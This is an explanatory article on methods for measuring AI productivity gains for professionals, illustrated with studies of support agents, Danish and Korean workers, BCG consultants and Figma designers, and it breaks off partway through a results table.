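# Measuring how much AI assistance helps professionals at work

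## What it means to measure the benefit of AI assistance

AI assistants are programs that write text or computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. Lawyers draft with them, physicians consult them about diagnoses, and programmers hand them much of the coding. Measuring the benefit of this help means estimating how much better people work with the tool than they would have without it. Researchers often call the difference *uplift*. Some mean a gain in speed and others a gain in the value of the work, so the word is clear only when the writer says which. (Writers on AI safety also use it for the help an AI gives to someone attempting harm.) The difference can be negative too, when the tool takes more time than it saves or makes the work worse.

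### Four meanings of "effective"

An AI tool can shorten the time a task takes, improve the quality of the result, let a person produce more, or make the work more valuable to whoever uses it. These gains often come together, but even on an ordinary task, a tool can produce one without another.

Suppose a partner in a law firm asks a junior lawyer whether a client can leave its office lease early. The memo would take six hours without AI, but the lawyer finishes it in three with an AI assistant, a 50% time saving. The lawyer uses the other three hours to write a second memo, about subletting, which doubles output. The partner finds the lease memo better organized than the lawyer's usual work, but it misses a clause in the client's lease that requires nine months' notice. A grader who looked at structure and prose would raise the memo's score, while one who knew the lease would lower it. The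 client mainly needed the notice date, and nobody had asked about subletting, so the client is worse off than with the slower memo.

Now suppose the lawyer uses the AI but still spends six hours on the memo, arguing the landlord's side against each draft, and finds a break clause they would have missed without the AI. The client saves months of rent, but measuring the time spent or the number of memos written would show no benefit.

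Of the four, value is the hardest to define. The Financial Times column *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* asks who determines the value of a piece of code or other knowledge work, and whether anyone needs the extra value that AI is supposed to add. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes speed from value because people shift their time towards tasks that AI speeds up, so the hours saved on those tasks can overstate the value gained.

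Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts. A typical paper used about five. Time was the most common category, but some researchers timed developers while others asked them to rate on a scale whether they had been faster. Because the measures differ so much, readers can compare the direction of the findings but seldom the size of the effects.

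### The counterfactual

The lease example assumed that the memo would have taken six hours without AI. In a real firm nobody would know this, because the lawyer would write the memo only once, with AI. What would have happened without the AI is called the *counterfactual*. J-PAL's *Why Randomize?*, an introduction from a research center that runs experiments on social programs, explains that nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have to infer it from a stand-in.

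The easiest substitute for measuring the benefit is to ask workers to estimate it. The Financial Times columnist answered a METR survey question about how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The columnist guessed perhaps an extra week, but added that it was hard to say. Anyone who answers has to imagine a month that did not happen, including the tasks they would have dropped and the colleagues they would have asked instead.

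Two other stand-ins are the same workers before they had the tool and other workers who do not use it. They look more objective, but the World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a textbook on judging whether programs work, calls both "counterfeit" estimates of the counterfactual.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

A before-and-after comparison is valid only if, as J-PAL specifies, nothing except the program affected the outcome. *Impact Evaluation in Practice* gives the example of a trainee whose income rises after a vocational course but might have risen anyway, through the trainee's own efforts or a change in the labor market. Similarly, if a law firm introduces an AI assistant in January and finds in June that memos take 20% less time, the assistant may not be the only cause. Over those months the junior lawyers gained experience, the firm may have bought a better legal database,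 and the questions may have become easier.

The benefit of an AI tool is also harder to measure when a firm gives the tool first to its weakest performers. A month's output reflects luck as well as skill, so people picked for a very bad March will on average have a better April with or without the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for AI experiments, warns that this pattern, called regression to the mean, can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

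Comparisons of keen AI users with non-users are distorted by a *selection effect*, because early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated and would probably have done better work anyway. The distortion can be large, as research on a workplace wellness program shows. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif studied a health program offered to a randomly chosen group of university employees in Illinois. Over 56% of the group took part. In the year before the program began, those who later joined already had healthier habits than those who didn't, and had spent an average of $1,373 less on medical care, according to Scientific American. The researchers then compared everyone who was offered the program with everyone who wasn't, and found no significant effect on medical spending, health behavior or productivity in the first year. Earlier studies that compared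 joiners with non-joiners had linked such programs to substantially better health, according to J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs*.

Selection can also make a tool look worse than it is, for instance if struggling workers are the first to start using it. The choice of tasks matters as well. If someone asks an AI for help only where they expect it to do well, their good results are a poor guide to how much it would help with the rest of their job.

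Researchers can remove part of these distortions by combining the two comparisons. Suppose the AI users in a firm wrote 20 memos a month before the tool arrived and 26 afterwards, while the non-users went from 18 to 21. The before-and-after comparison gives a benefit of six memos a month, and comparing the two groups afterwards gives five. Subtracting the non-users' improvement of three from the users' improvement of six gives three, the difference-in-differences estimate. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have improved by the same amount without AI, which is doubtful if the users are more ambitious.

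The assumption is easier to believe when access to the tool doesn't depend on enthusiasm for it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts experienced in running studies of how AI affects human performance, and one described phased rollouts as a missed opportunity. Companies often cannot give everyone a new tool at once, so if server capacity or geography determines the order, the people still waiting are a reasonable comparison group.

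### Randomized trials and confidence intervals

In a *randomized trial*, researchers decide by chance who gets the AI, for example by tossing a coin for each of 200 lawyers. With enough lawyers, the two groups will on average be alike in experience, ambition, and even traits that nobody thought to measure, so the group without AI shows roughly how the other group would have done without it. Researchers can also randomize by task, so that each lawyer writes some memos with AI and some without, and compare each lawyer's work under the two conditions. Some trials take place in a laboratory, where researchers control the conditions, and others in real workplaces. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) treats the two as complementary, since laboratory trials are better at isolating causes and workplace trials are better at capturing how people behave on the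 job.

This method is harder to apply to AI than to a drug. A patient without the drug usually cannot get it, as an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed, but a participant without AI can open a chatbot in another window. Participants also know whether they are using AI, and their expectations may change how hard they work, although researchers can still hide from the graders which group produced which work. "Without AI" is also vague, because the comparison group may have a search engine or an editor that already completes lines of code. The company behind the AI may also update it during the study.

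Many trials randomize access to an AI assistant but let people ignore it. If half of the lawyers with access never open the assistant, the average effect across the whole group will be about half the effect on those who use it. The group average is useful to a firm deciding whether to buy licenses, and the effect on users is useful to a lawyer deciding whether to use the assistant.

Even when lawyers are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, the two groups will differ a little by chance. A *confidence interval* gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose a trial finds that memos take 20% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% less to 5% more. The best single estimate is 20% less time, but the data are also reasonably compatible with no effect or a slight slowdown. The trial was too small to tell whether the tool saves time,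 so it doesn't show that the tool has no effect. A much larger trial might give an interval from 24% less to 16% less, which excludes no effect.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method over many uses. If researchers repeatedly calculated such intervals in valid studies, about 95% of them would contain the true effect, but this is not the probability that one particular interval does. The interval also depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including the assumption that the groups were comparable. A survey of a million AI enthusiasts and a million people who avoid AI would give a very narrow interval around a number distorted by selection.

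### What the benefit depends on

A well-run trial measures the effect of one tool on certain people doing certain work, and the result can change if any of these changes. Much of the variation comes from the task. An assistant that summarizes a long deposition well may be little help in judging which argument will persuade a particular judge. If researchers test it only on judging arguments, they will find little benefit. If they test it on short, tidy exercises, they may find a benefit that disappears in a project lasting weeks. Some tasks leave little room for improvement because people already do them almost perfectly.

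The benefit also depends on the user's skills and the material they provide. Professional skill helps a lawyer notice that a cited case does not support the point. Skill with the AI includes knowing what to ask, how to read the answer, and when to try again. One expert in the study by Paskov and colleagues expected little gain for a complete novice, but thought the same person might use the tool successfully after six months of learning about it. The memo in the lease example missed the notice clause because the lawyer had described the lease to the assistant without giving it the document.

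The benefit also depends on what happens after the tool produces its draft. Someone has to check the work, and it may be a different person from the one who saved time. If a junior lawyer saves three hours and a partner spends two more on review, the firm has gained one hour, but it may have lost money because the partner's time costs more. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a paper on an experiment with designers, notes the same tradeoff in earlier research on coding, where the need to verify and test AI output offset faster completion. The benefit also depends on when the work is used. If a memo is finished three hours sooner but then waits a week for a meeting, the client gains nothing from the time saved.

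### Why professional work is hard to score

Researchers who want to measure more than speed have to decide what counts as good work, and professional work seldom has a single correct answer. Two capable lawyers will write different memos on the same lease, and each can defend their own. Graders therefore have to use judgment, and they disagree. When their scores for the same piece of work vary widely, a small study can miss a modest improvement.

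A simple scoring rule produces more consistent scores but may measure the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study reported as measuring writing quality that in fact measures word count or grammar. AI systems easily produce long, fluent text, so such a score can rise without any improvement in quality. According to the guidelines, even a sound experiment fails to answer the intended question if its outcome measure is badly chosen.

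Errors also surface late. Nobody may notice the missing notice clause until the landlord refuses to end the lease a year later, and a flaw in a program can go unnoticed until the program receives an unusual input. A study that scores the work on the day of delivery counts both the lease and the program as successes. Following the work for longer would catch more of these errors, but people and tools change in the meantime, which makes it harder to tell what the AI caused.

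Researchers have measured the benefit of AI in several ways, and each captures a different part of it. Randomized trials give the firmest evidence of what AI caused, but they are expensive and usually cover a limited set of tasks. Workplace records, such as a call center's logs or a country's wage register, cover real work over months or years, but researchers have to find a credible comparison group within them. In blind grading, experts assess quality without knowing whether a person or an AI produced the work, though only as far as they can judge it from the finished piece. Surveys are cheap and can cover things that logs don't record, but METR cautions that respondents have difficulty answering complex questions about quantities accurately. Chatbot logs span a huge range of tasks, but only tasks that people chose to bring to the AI, which is one reason METR does not equate the time saved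 on them with the gain in overall productivity. Counts of output, such as lines of code, are easy to collect over long periods but show little about whether anyone needed the extra work.

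## Support agents and Danish workers: gains in workplace and wage records

Customer support is unusual among office jobs because employers already measure its output. Support software logs each conversation, how long it lasted and whether the agent solved the problem. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such logs in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) to study 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. The average chat took about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what had gone wrong.

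Some of the agents got an AI assistant that followed the chat, proposed replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the proposals and could edit or ignore them. The assistant's developers built it on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which they trained further on past support chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. The company introduced the assistant mainly in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021, about two years before ChatGPT came out. Today's models are far more capable, so the size of the gain reflects the technology of that time.

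### How a staggered rollout yields an estimate

The company could not give everyone the assistant at once. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the budget covered a limited number of users. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions to keep the service running. The share of agents with the assistant in an average team rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% by January 2021. For several months, agents with and without it worked through the same tax season and software bugs.

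Simple comparisons of these agents overstate how much the assistant helped. Agents who never got it resolved 1.7 issues an hour and agents who had it resolved 2.5, which suggests a gain of almost half, but the second group was already resolving 2.0 an hour before getting it. Measured against their own past, they gained a quarter, which is still too high because agents improve with practice. New agents without the assistant went from about 1.8 issues an hour to about 2.5 in their first eight to ten months.

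Difference-in-differences, the subtraction that the law firm example used for one group of AI users and one of non-users, deals with both problems. A staggered rollout lets researchers repeat it for each wave of users. Suppose that three agents resolve the following numbers of issues per hour:

| Agent | October | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (assistant from November) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
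| Ben (assistant from January) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Carla (no assistant) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Between October and December Ana improves by 0.5, while Ben and Carla, who are still working without the assistant, improve by 0.2, a difference of 0.3. Between December and February Ben, who now has the assistant, improves by 0.4 and Carla, who still doesn't, improves by 0.1, which is again a difference of 0.3. Ana was the best of the three from the start, but this doesn't affect the result because the method compares improvements rather than levels.

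Ana would be a misleading second comparison for Ben in February, even though her access did not change between December and February. She is still improving by 0.2, partly because she is getting better at using the assistant, and subtracting that improvement would cut Ben's estimated gain to 0.2. Common regression methods make comparisons like this automatically, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran their analysis with several newer methods designed for the problem and got similar results.

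Their main regression does the subtraction for all agents and months together. It adjusts for differences between individual agents, calendar months, and months of experience, and the researchers attribute the remaining difference to the assistant. When they adjusted only for time and location, they estimated a gain of 0.47 issues resolved per hour, or 24%. Adjusting for the individual agent and for experience as well lowered the estimate to 0.30, or 15%.

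Managers decided who trained first and may have picked agents who were already improving faster, which would inflate the estimate. To check this, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date the first person on the agent's team got access, which depends less on the individual. The estimated gains in speed hardly changed, and the gain in issues resolved rose to 0.55 an hour. The managers' choices are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a single figure of 15% understates the uncertainty about the true gain.

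The company had also run a small randomized trial with about 50 agents in August 2020. The researchers did not know which agents were in the control group, so they compared the agents chosen to get the assistant with all others who lacked it. The results were similar, but without its control group the trial adds little independent support.

### Which agents gained, and whether quality held up

The gain appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady. Almost all of it was in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter and agents handled more of them at once, so the number of chats per hour rose by about 15%.

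Beginners gained most. Agents with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year showed no gain. The pattern by skill was similar. The weakest fifth of agents, ranked on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant, resolved 36% more issues an hour, and the strongest fifth showed no significant change. With the assistant, new agents reached 2.5 issues an hour in two months. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported slightly different figures in their 2023 working paper, 14% on average and 34% for novices and low-skilled workers.)

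The researchers plotted the raw figures and found that output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds of agents after they received the assistant. If regression to the mean had caused this gap between weak and strong agents, the strongest agents should have got worse.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured quality mainly by the share of chats that ended with the problem solved and by a satisfaction survey of randomly selected customers. The share of solved chats rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and satisfaction did not change. Customers asked to speak to a manager almost 25% less often. The most skilled agents' resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. The researchers suggest that these agents may have accepted an adequate proposal where they would once have written a better answer. The outsourcing firms that employed many of the agents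 did not record resolution rates consistently, so the 15% gain comes from a subset of the agents.

The usual explanation for the beginners' advantage is that the assistant, which was trained on the best agents' chats, passed on their habits. Agents who followed its suggestions more often also gained more. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions. The fifth who followed the most in their first month gained about 25%, while the fifth who followed the fewest gained about 10%. Weak and strong agents followed suggestions about equally often. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a different pattern in a later field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where the weakest fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%.

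Agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When technical faults cut it off for minutes or hours, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. Outages were rare, so these estimates are imprecise. If the effect is real, an experiment that switched the tool on and off for the same worker would understate its benefit, because the worker would still benefit from that learning in the "off" periods.

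### Danish workers: time saved, pay unchanged

The 15% applies to one tool, in one occupation, at one company. To see whether gains like this reach the wider labor market, researchers need to track workers at many employers over time. Denmark's records are unusually good for this because its tax authorities collect every employee's pay, hours and occupation each month. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked these records to surveys about AI chatbots. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded, from 11 occupations in which chatbots can plausibly save time, including software development, law, accounting, teaching and customer support.

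About one in five invited workers responded. To check whether non-respondents differed much, the researchers randomly varied the reward for taking part and found similar results among people who needed more persuading.

Users of chatbots reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. The researchers calculated this from how often people said they used a chatbot and how much time they said they saved on days when they did. They counted an answer of "15 to 60 minutes" as 37.5 minutes, so a worker who saved that much once a week saved 1.6% of a 40-hour week, and one who did so daily saved 7.8%. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the average is 3.0%, with marketing staff at 6.1%, software developers at 5.6% and teachers at 0.7%. About 40% of the respondents had never used a chatbot at work. If they saved nothing, the average saving across everyone in these occupations was a little under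 2%.

In the pay records, chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar workers in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they reflect a selection effect rather than a benefit of chatbots. Using difference-in-differences with that month as the dividing line, the researchers found no change in users' earnings or recorded hours relative to non-users.

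This null result is precise. The 2025 version covered pay up to June 2024, and its confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1%. The revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), extends the data to December 2024 and gives a more cautious limit of 2%. The estimates for single occupations are much less precise. In the 2025 version, they generally excluded only changes above 6%, which is about the share of their time that marketing staff reported saving.

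Productivity can rise without a measurable change in pay. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. If people save 2.8% of their time and 7% of that gain reaches their pay, earnings rise by 0.2%, a tenth of the smallest effect that the revised study can rule out. Recorded hours can also miss productivity gains, since they fall only if someone shortens the working day. Workers' own impressions match the pay records, with 97.7% of chatbot users saying the tools had not affected their earnings.

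Difference-in-differences measures how users fared relative to non-users, so it would also miss any change that affected both groups equally, such as employers holding down everyone's pay because they expected AI to replace staff. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such a change and found little sign of one. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20%, and 99.5% of non-users reported no effect on their earnings.

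Chatbot users did differ from non-users in one outcome, being more likely to have changed occupation by December 2024. The pay of those who switched had grown 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers. Few users switched, so average pay did not change. The comparison also does not show that chatbots caused the raises, because people often change occupation for better pay.

### A survey of the whole workforce

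The Danish figures cover only occupations in which AI is likely to help. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea for the country's central bank in May and June 2025. Their sample represents all occupations, including manual ones. For each of their main tasks, workers reported how AI had changed the hours the task took and how much they now produced, taking their earlier output as 100.

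Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, working time was 3.8% shorter. These users made up 37% of the workforce, so the average saving across all workers was 1.4%. Savings varied widely among users. About half reported savings close to zero, a small group reported more than 20%, and some said their work now took longer.

The correlation between time saved and output was almost zero, at 0.008. After adjusting for age, education, occupation and other traits, Suh and Oh estimated that each additional 1% of time saved went with 0.00% more output, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3% less to 0.3% more. The figure would have been about 1% if workers had turned all the saved time into extra work of the same kind. The interval rules that out, but workers may still have converted part of the time, and errors in their guesses about how much they saved would also pull the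 estimate towards zero.

### Why 15% and 3% can both be right

The 15% gain among support agents is in issues resolved per hour, while the Danish and Korean figures are for time saved. Resolving 15% more issues an hour means spending about 13% less time on each, so the fair comparison is between time savings of 13% for support agents, 3% for Danish chatbot users and 1.4% for the whole Korean workforce. The gap is still large and has several possible explanations.

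One explanation is the share of work that involves AI. Support agents spend their shifts in chats, and the assistant normally made suggestions in 60% to 70% of them. A lawyer or an accountant may use a chatbot for an hour and then go to meetings. If AI shortens a fifth of someone's work by 15%, that person saves 3% of the week. The surveys support this explanation. Only 16% of the Danish respondents used a chatbot daily, and in Korea a single task accounted for about 70% of the time that a typical user saved.

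Another possible reason for the gap is that researchers chose a job in which AI helps a great deal. Humlum and Vestergaard give this as one of their two reasons why experiments find larger gains than their survey, and it fits the wide range of savings across occupations, from teachers to marketing staff. But it can't explain the whole gap, because customer support is one of the 11 Danish occupations, and the chatbot users in it reported saving 3.0% of their hours, exactly the average. Part of the gap therefore remains within customer support. The American company's tool was built into its chat software and trained on its own best agents, while most Danish users relied on ChatGPT. The 15% gain at the American company also comes from logs, while the 3% saving in Denmark comes from workers' estimates, which can be badly wrong.

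Their other reason is that many employers have not invested in making the tools useful. The survey allows a partial test of this, because otherwise similar firms took different approaches. In the 2025 version, users reported benefits 10% to 40% greater where their employer encouraged chatbots. Even a 40% increase would raise a saving of 3% only to about 4%, well short of 13%. Employers also chose their own policies, so some of the difference may come from the kind of firm that encourages AI.

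The last reason is what people do with the time they save. When a support agent finishes a chat early, another customer is waiting, so the saved minutes turn into more resolved issues. Few jobs have such a queue. Among Danish users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. AI itself creates some of this other work, such as checking its drafts or, for teachers, spotting homework that students had it write. Among Korean users, by contrast, the share of work time spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers used most of the gain to make their day easier. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't establish how much of the saved time became rest.

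Pay records can't show the full benefit of AI either. A lawyer who spends a saved hour on more careful research may produce something valuable without earning more or working fewer recorded hours. That value might show up in the employer's revenue, but Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, before most workers had used a chatbot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, could count what the agents produced but had no data on their pay.

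## Consultants and product designers: the benefit depends on the task

A support agent does much the same work in every shift, so one figure can describe most of what an assistant adds. Management consultants, who advise companies on strategy, may invent products, analyze sales figures and draft a memo to a chief executive in the same week, and an AI model that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at another. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the benefit can vary between such tasks. In the study, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave some of its consultants work that suited the AI and others a problem that the AI got wrong.

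### Two experiments with the same three groups

BCG collected the data in the spring of 2023 and passed them to the researchers for analysis. Three of the nine researchers worked at BCG, and another, Karim Lakhani, advised the firm on AI. The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants in non-managerial roles. Of the participants, 385 were randomly assigned to tasks about launching a new shoe, and the other 373 to a business case about a fashion company.

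In each experiment, every consultant first did a similar task without AI to set a baseline score. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training. GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time, and the consultants used it through a chat tool that recorded every exchange. The training used videos and documents to teach them how to write effective prompts, the instructions that a user types. Each group had 119 to 130 members. Nearly everyone with access (97.6%) used the AI at least once, so the averages for the groups with access also describe the people who used it.

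Consultants in the shoe experiment had 90 minutes for 18 tasks. These included listing ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release, and writing an inspirational memo to employees. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the tasks covered almost the whole process of developing a shoe. Three business school students scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI, and the researchers averaged their scores.

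In the business case, the chief executive of a fictional company, Kleding, wants to know which of its three brands, for men, women or children, to invest in for revenue growth. The consultants had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The interviews contained details that changed the answer, though the spreadsheet seemed sufficient on its own. Other BCG consultants marked each recommendation as right or wrong.

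The participants had reason to try hard because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus, the bottom 5% lost that credit, and BCG told supervisors who was in the top 20%. The firm rewards the quality of work delivered on time, regardless of the minutes spent on it, so the researchers caution that the effects may differ in jobs that pay for speed.

### Better shoe plans, worse advice

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
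|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: time to reach the last task | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Shoe: average quality score (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Case: time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Case: coherence of the memo (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

AI improved every measure on the shoe tasks. Consultants reached the last task in 28% less time with GPT-4 alone and 22% less with GPT-4 and training. Those without AI used 84 of their 90 minutes on average and left about three tasks undone, so the time limit probably made the time savings look smaller than they were.

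Quality scores were 30% higher with GPT-4 alone and 34% higher with GPT-4 and training. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in a working paper of the same title, had reported a gain of more than 40%, using two graders per answer instead of three. These percentages depend heavily on how strict the graders are. When the researchers had GPT-4 score the same answers, AI raised scores by 1.2 to 1.3 points, close to the 1.3 to 1.5 points with human graders. But GPT-4 graded more leniently, giving answers written without AI an average of 7.1, so a similar gain in points came to only 17% to 19%.

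The researchers also hired design students with experience in footwear, who might be harder to impress with fluent business prose. Across all 18 tasks, these specialists scored the answers written with AI 36% to 39% higher. When they rated only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gain fell to 12% to 14%.

In the working paper, the researchers also measured how similar the consultants' shoe ideas were to one another, which scores for individual ideas can't show. Ideas from consultants with AI were more alike than ideas from those without it, and ideas from 100 separate ChatGPT sessions with no consultant involved were the most alike. This similarity doesn't hurt a manager who needs one decent proposal, but it might hurt a company that asks 50 people for ideas in the hope of an unusual one.

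On the business case, the share of right answers fell by 14 percentage points with GPT-4 alone (95% confidence interval about 4 to 24) and by 24 points with GPT-4 and training (14 to 35). Combining the two groups gives the trial's best-known figure, a drop of 19 points. Consultants with AI also finished sooner, taking 18% less time without training and 30% less with it.

Their memos were nonetheless better written. Graders who had not been told the right answer gave memos written with AI 18% to 25% higher scores for how clear, persuasive and coherent they were. The improvement appeared whether the memo's recommendation was right or wrong. If the researchers had measured only time and writing quality, they would have concluded that AI helped on this task too.

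### What training and baseline skill changed

On the shoe tasks, training raised the average quality score from 5.7 to 5.9, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. It made no clear difference to speed or to the number of tasks completed. On the business case, trained consultants finished about five minutes sooner than untrained ones with the same AI, but 60% of them were right, compared with 70.6% of the untrained ones. The evidence that training reduced accuracy is weaker than the evidence that AI did. If training had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

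Records from the shoe experiment suggest how training could help on one task and hurt on another. Most consultants submitted GPT-4's text with few changes, and trained consultants changed it even less. On the shoe tasks, answers closer to the AI's text scored higher. On the business case, leaving the AI's text mostly unchanged would have carried its error into the memo. The researchers could not tell whether trained consultants copied more because their prompts had produced better drafts or because they trusted the AI more.

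About two-thirds of the consultants with AI still got the business case right. The researchers describe two ways of working among them. "Centaurs" divided the work, for example by choosing the brand themselves and having the AI draft the memo, while "cyborgs" worked with the AI at every step, questioning its answers and asking it to check them. In 2023 the researchers were still investigating whether either approach led to better results.

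Weaker consultants seemed to gain more on the shoe tasks. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary of the trial, consultants who scored in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the top half by 11%. The working paper gave 43% and 17%. All these figures compare consultants' scores on the shoe tasks with their own baseline scores. A reader of One Useful Thing, the newsletter of Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, objected that the pattern looked like regression to the mean, because some people in the bottom half had just done unusually badly on the baseline task.

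The published estimates make this objection hard to dismiss. Consultants who scored one point higher on the baseline task scored only 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks, on average. Two consultants who scored 4 and 5 on the baseline task might therefore score 5.7 and about 5.9 on the shoe tasks. The weaker one would then have improved by 43% and the stronger one by 17%, even if AI helped both equally. A sound test would compare the bottom half with AI to the bottom half without it, and likewise for the top half. The 0.17 is an average over all three groups, so it cannot replace that test. Even so, the trial's figures by skill level are weaker evidence than those for support agents, whose output the researchers could follow for months.

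### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain the opposite results with the idea of a *jagged frontier*, an uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly. In One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, Mollick compares it to a fortress wall. Tasks get harder with distance from the center, and the AI can do whatever lies inside the wall. The wall juts far out in some places and folds back in others, so two tasks that look equally hard can lie on different sides. Mollick's example from 2023 is that GPT-4 wrote good sonnets but could not reliably write a poem of exactly 50 words, because it processes text in fragments called tokens instead of whole words.

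The consultants also couldn't tell which tasks the AI would do badly. They knew both kinds of work well, but the business case gave no sign that the AI's answer would be wrong, and those who relied on it finished sooner but gave worse advice.

In the published paper, the frontier separates tasks on which people do better with AI from those on which they do worse. This differs slightly from Mollick's wall, which marks the limit of what the AI can do alone. A lawyer might get a useful first draft from a model that could not finish the job, and a careful consultant might catch an error that the model missed. The researchers registered their design and main analyses before the trial, but not the idea of the frontier. The results fit the idea, but the trial was not designed to test it.

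The researchers tested both sets of tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and revised them several times until each fell on the intended side of what GPT-4 could do well. For the shoe experiment, they confirmed that simple prompts produced good answers. They designed the business case, in the words of the working paper, "so that GPT-4 would make an error". The trial therefore shows that AI makes skilled people worse at some realistic consulting tasks, but not how common those tasks are. Its results are equally compatible with one task in five resembling the Kleding case, which would be a serious problem for a consulting firm, and with one in 500, which would be a minor one.

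The same selection effect applies to the gains. The 30% improvement in quality comes from tasks that the researchers had already seen GPT-4 do well, so it is not an estimate for consulting work in general. The researchers relied on the judgment of senior BCG staff to make the shoe tasks and the business case comparably complex, and did not measure whether they were equally hard. The working paper mentions that it was difficult to find a task on which consultants would reliably beat the AI. This is weak evidence that such tasks were uncommon even in 2023, because the researchers were looking for one suitable example rather than surveying consulting work. To estimate the share of such tasks, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from consultants' real work and test people with and without AI on all of them.

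Newer models have probably moved the boundary. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, gave AI models 615 questions from 238 business school cases and had another AI model grade the answers against the instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered 88% of what the instructors expected, and GPT-5.4 87%. Scores rose by about 23 percentage points in the two years between GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model the consultants used, and GPT-5.4.

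Complete answers were much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every criterion on just under half of the questions, and GPT-5.4 on slightly fewer. A missing criterion may be trivial, but an answer can also earn most of the credit while missing the point that decides the case. The Kleding case depended on details that were easy to overlook. Patel and colleagues tested models working alone and did not include the Kleding case. Their results make it likely that a current model would do better on that case, but they do not show whether consultants have become better at noticing when a model is wrong.

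### Designers and product managers

The consulting trial set a fixed time for the shoe tasks and measured quality. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* instead set a fixed result and measured how long people took to reach it. For this study, four researchers at the design software company Figma tested their company's own product, Figma Make, which creates and edits app designs from instructions typed into a chat. An outside firm, MeasuringU, recruited the participants and supervised the sessions.

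The participants were 50 product designers, who design the screens of apps and websites, and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do and work with designers. All had at least two years of experience and opened a Figma file at least once a month, but the designers used Figma far more often. Within each profession, 25 randomly chosen people got access to Figma Make and a five-minute introduction to it, while the other 25 edited by hand.

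Everyone attempted the same three changes to one social media app, in the same order: making a dark version of a screen, adding a "Help and Support" option to a menu, and building a comment panel that opened at a click. For each change, they received a starting design and a picture of the finished result. Moderators stopped the clock only when the work matched the picture. The table shows how much access to Figma Make changed the time taken, in minutes and seconds. An asterisk marks estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from no effect.

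| | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark version | 1:21 longer* | 3:13 shorter* |
| Menu option | 1:10 shorter* | 4:34 shorter |
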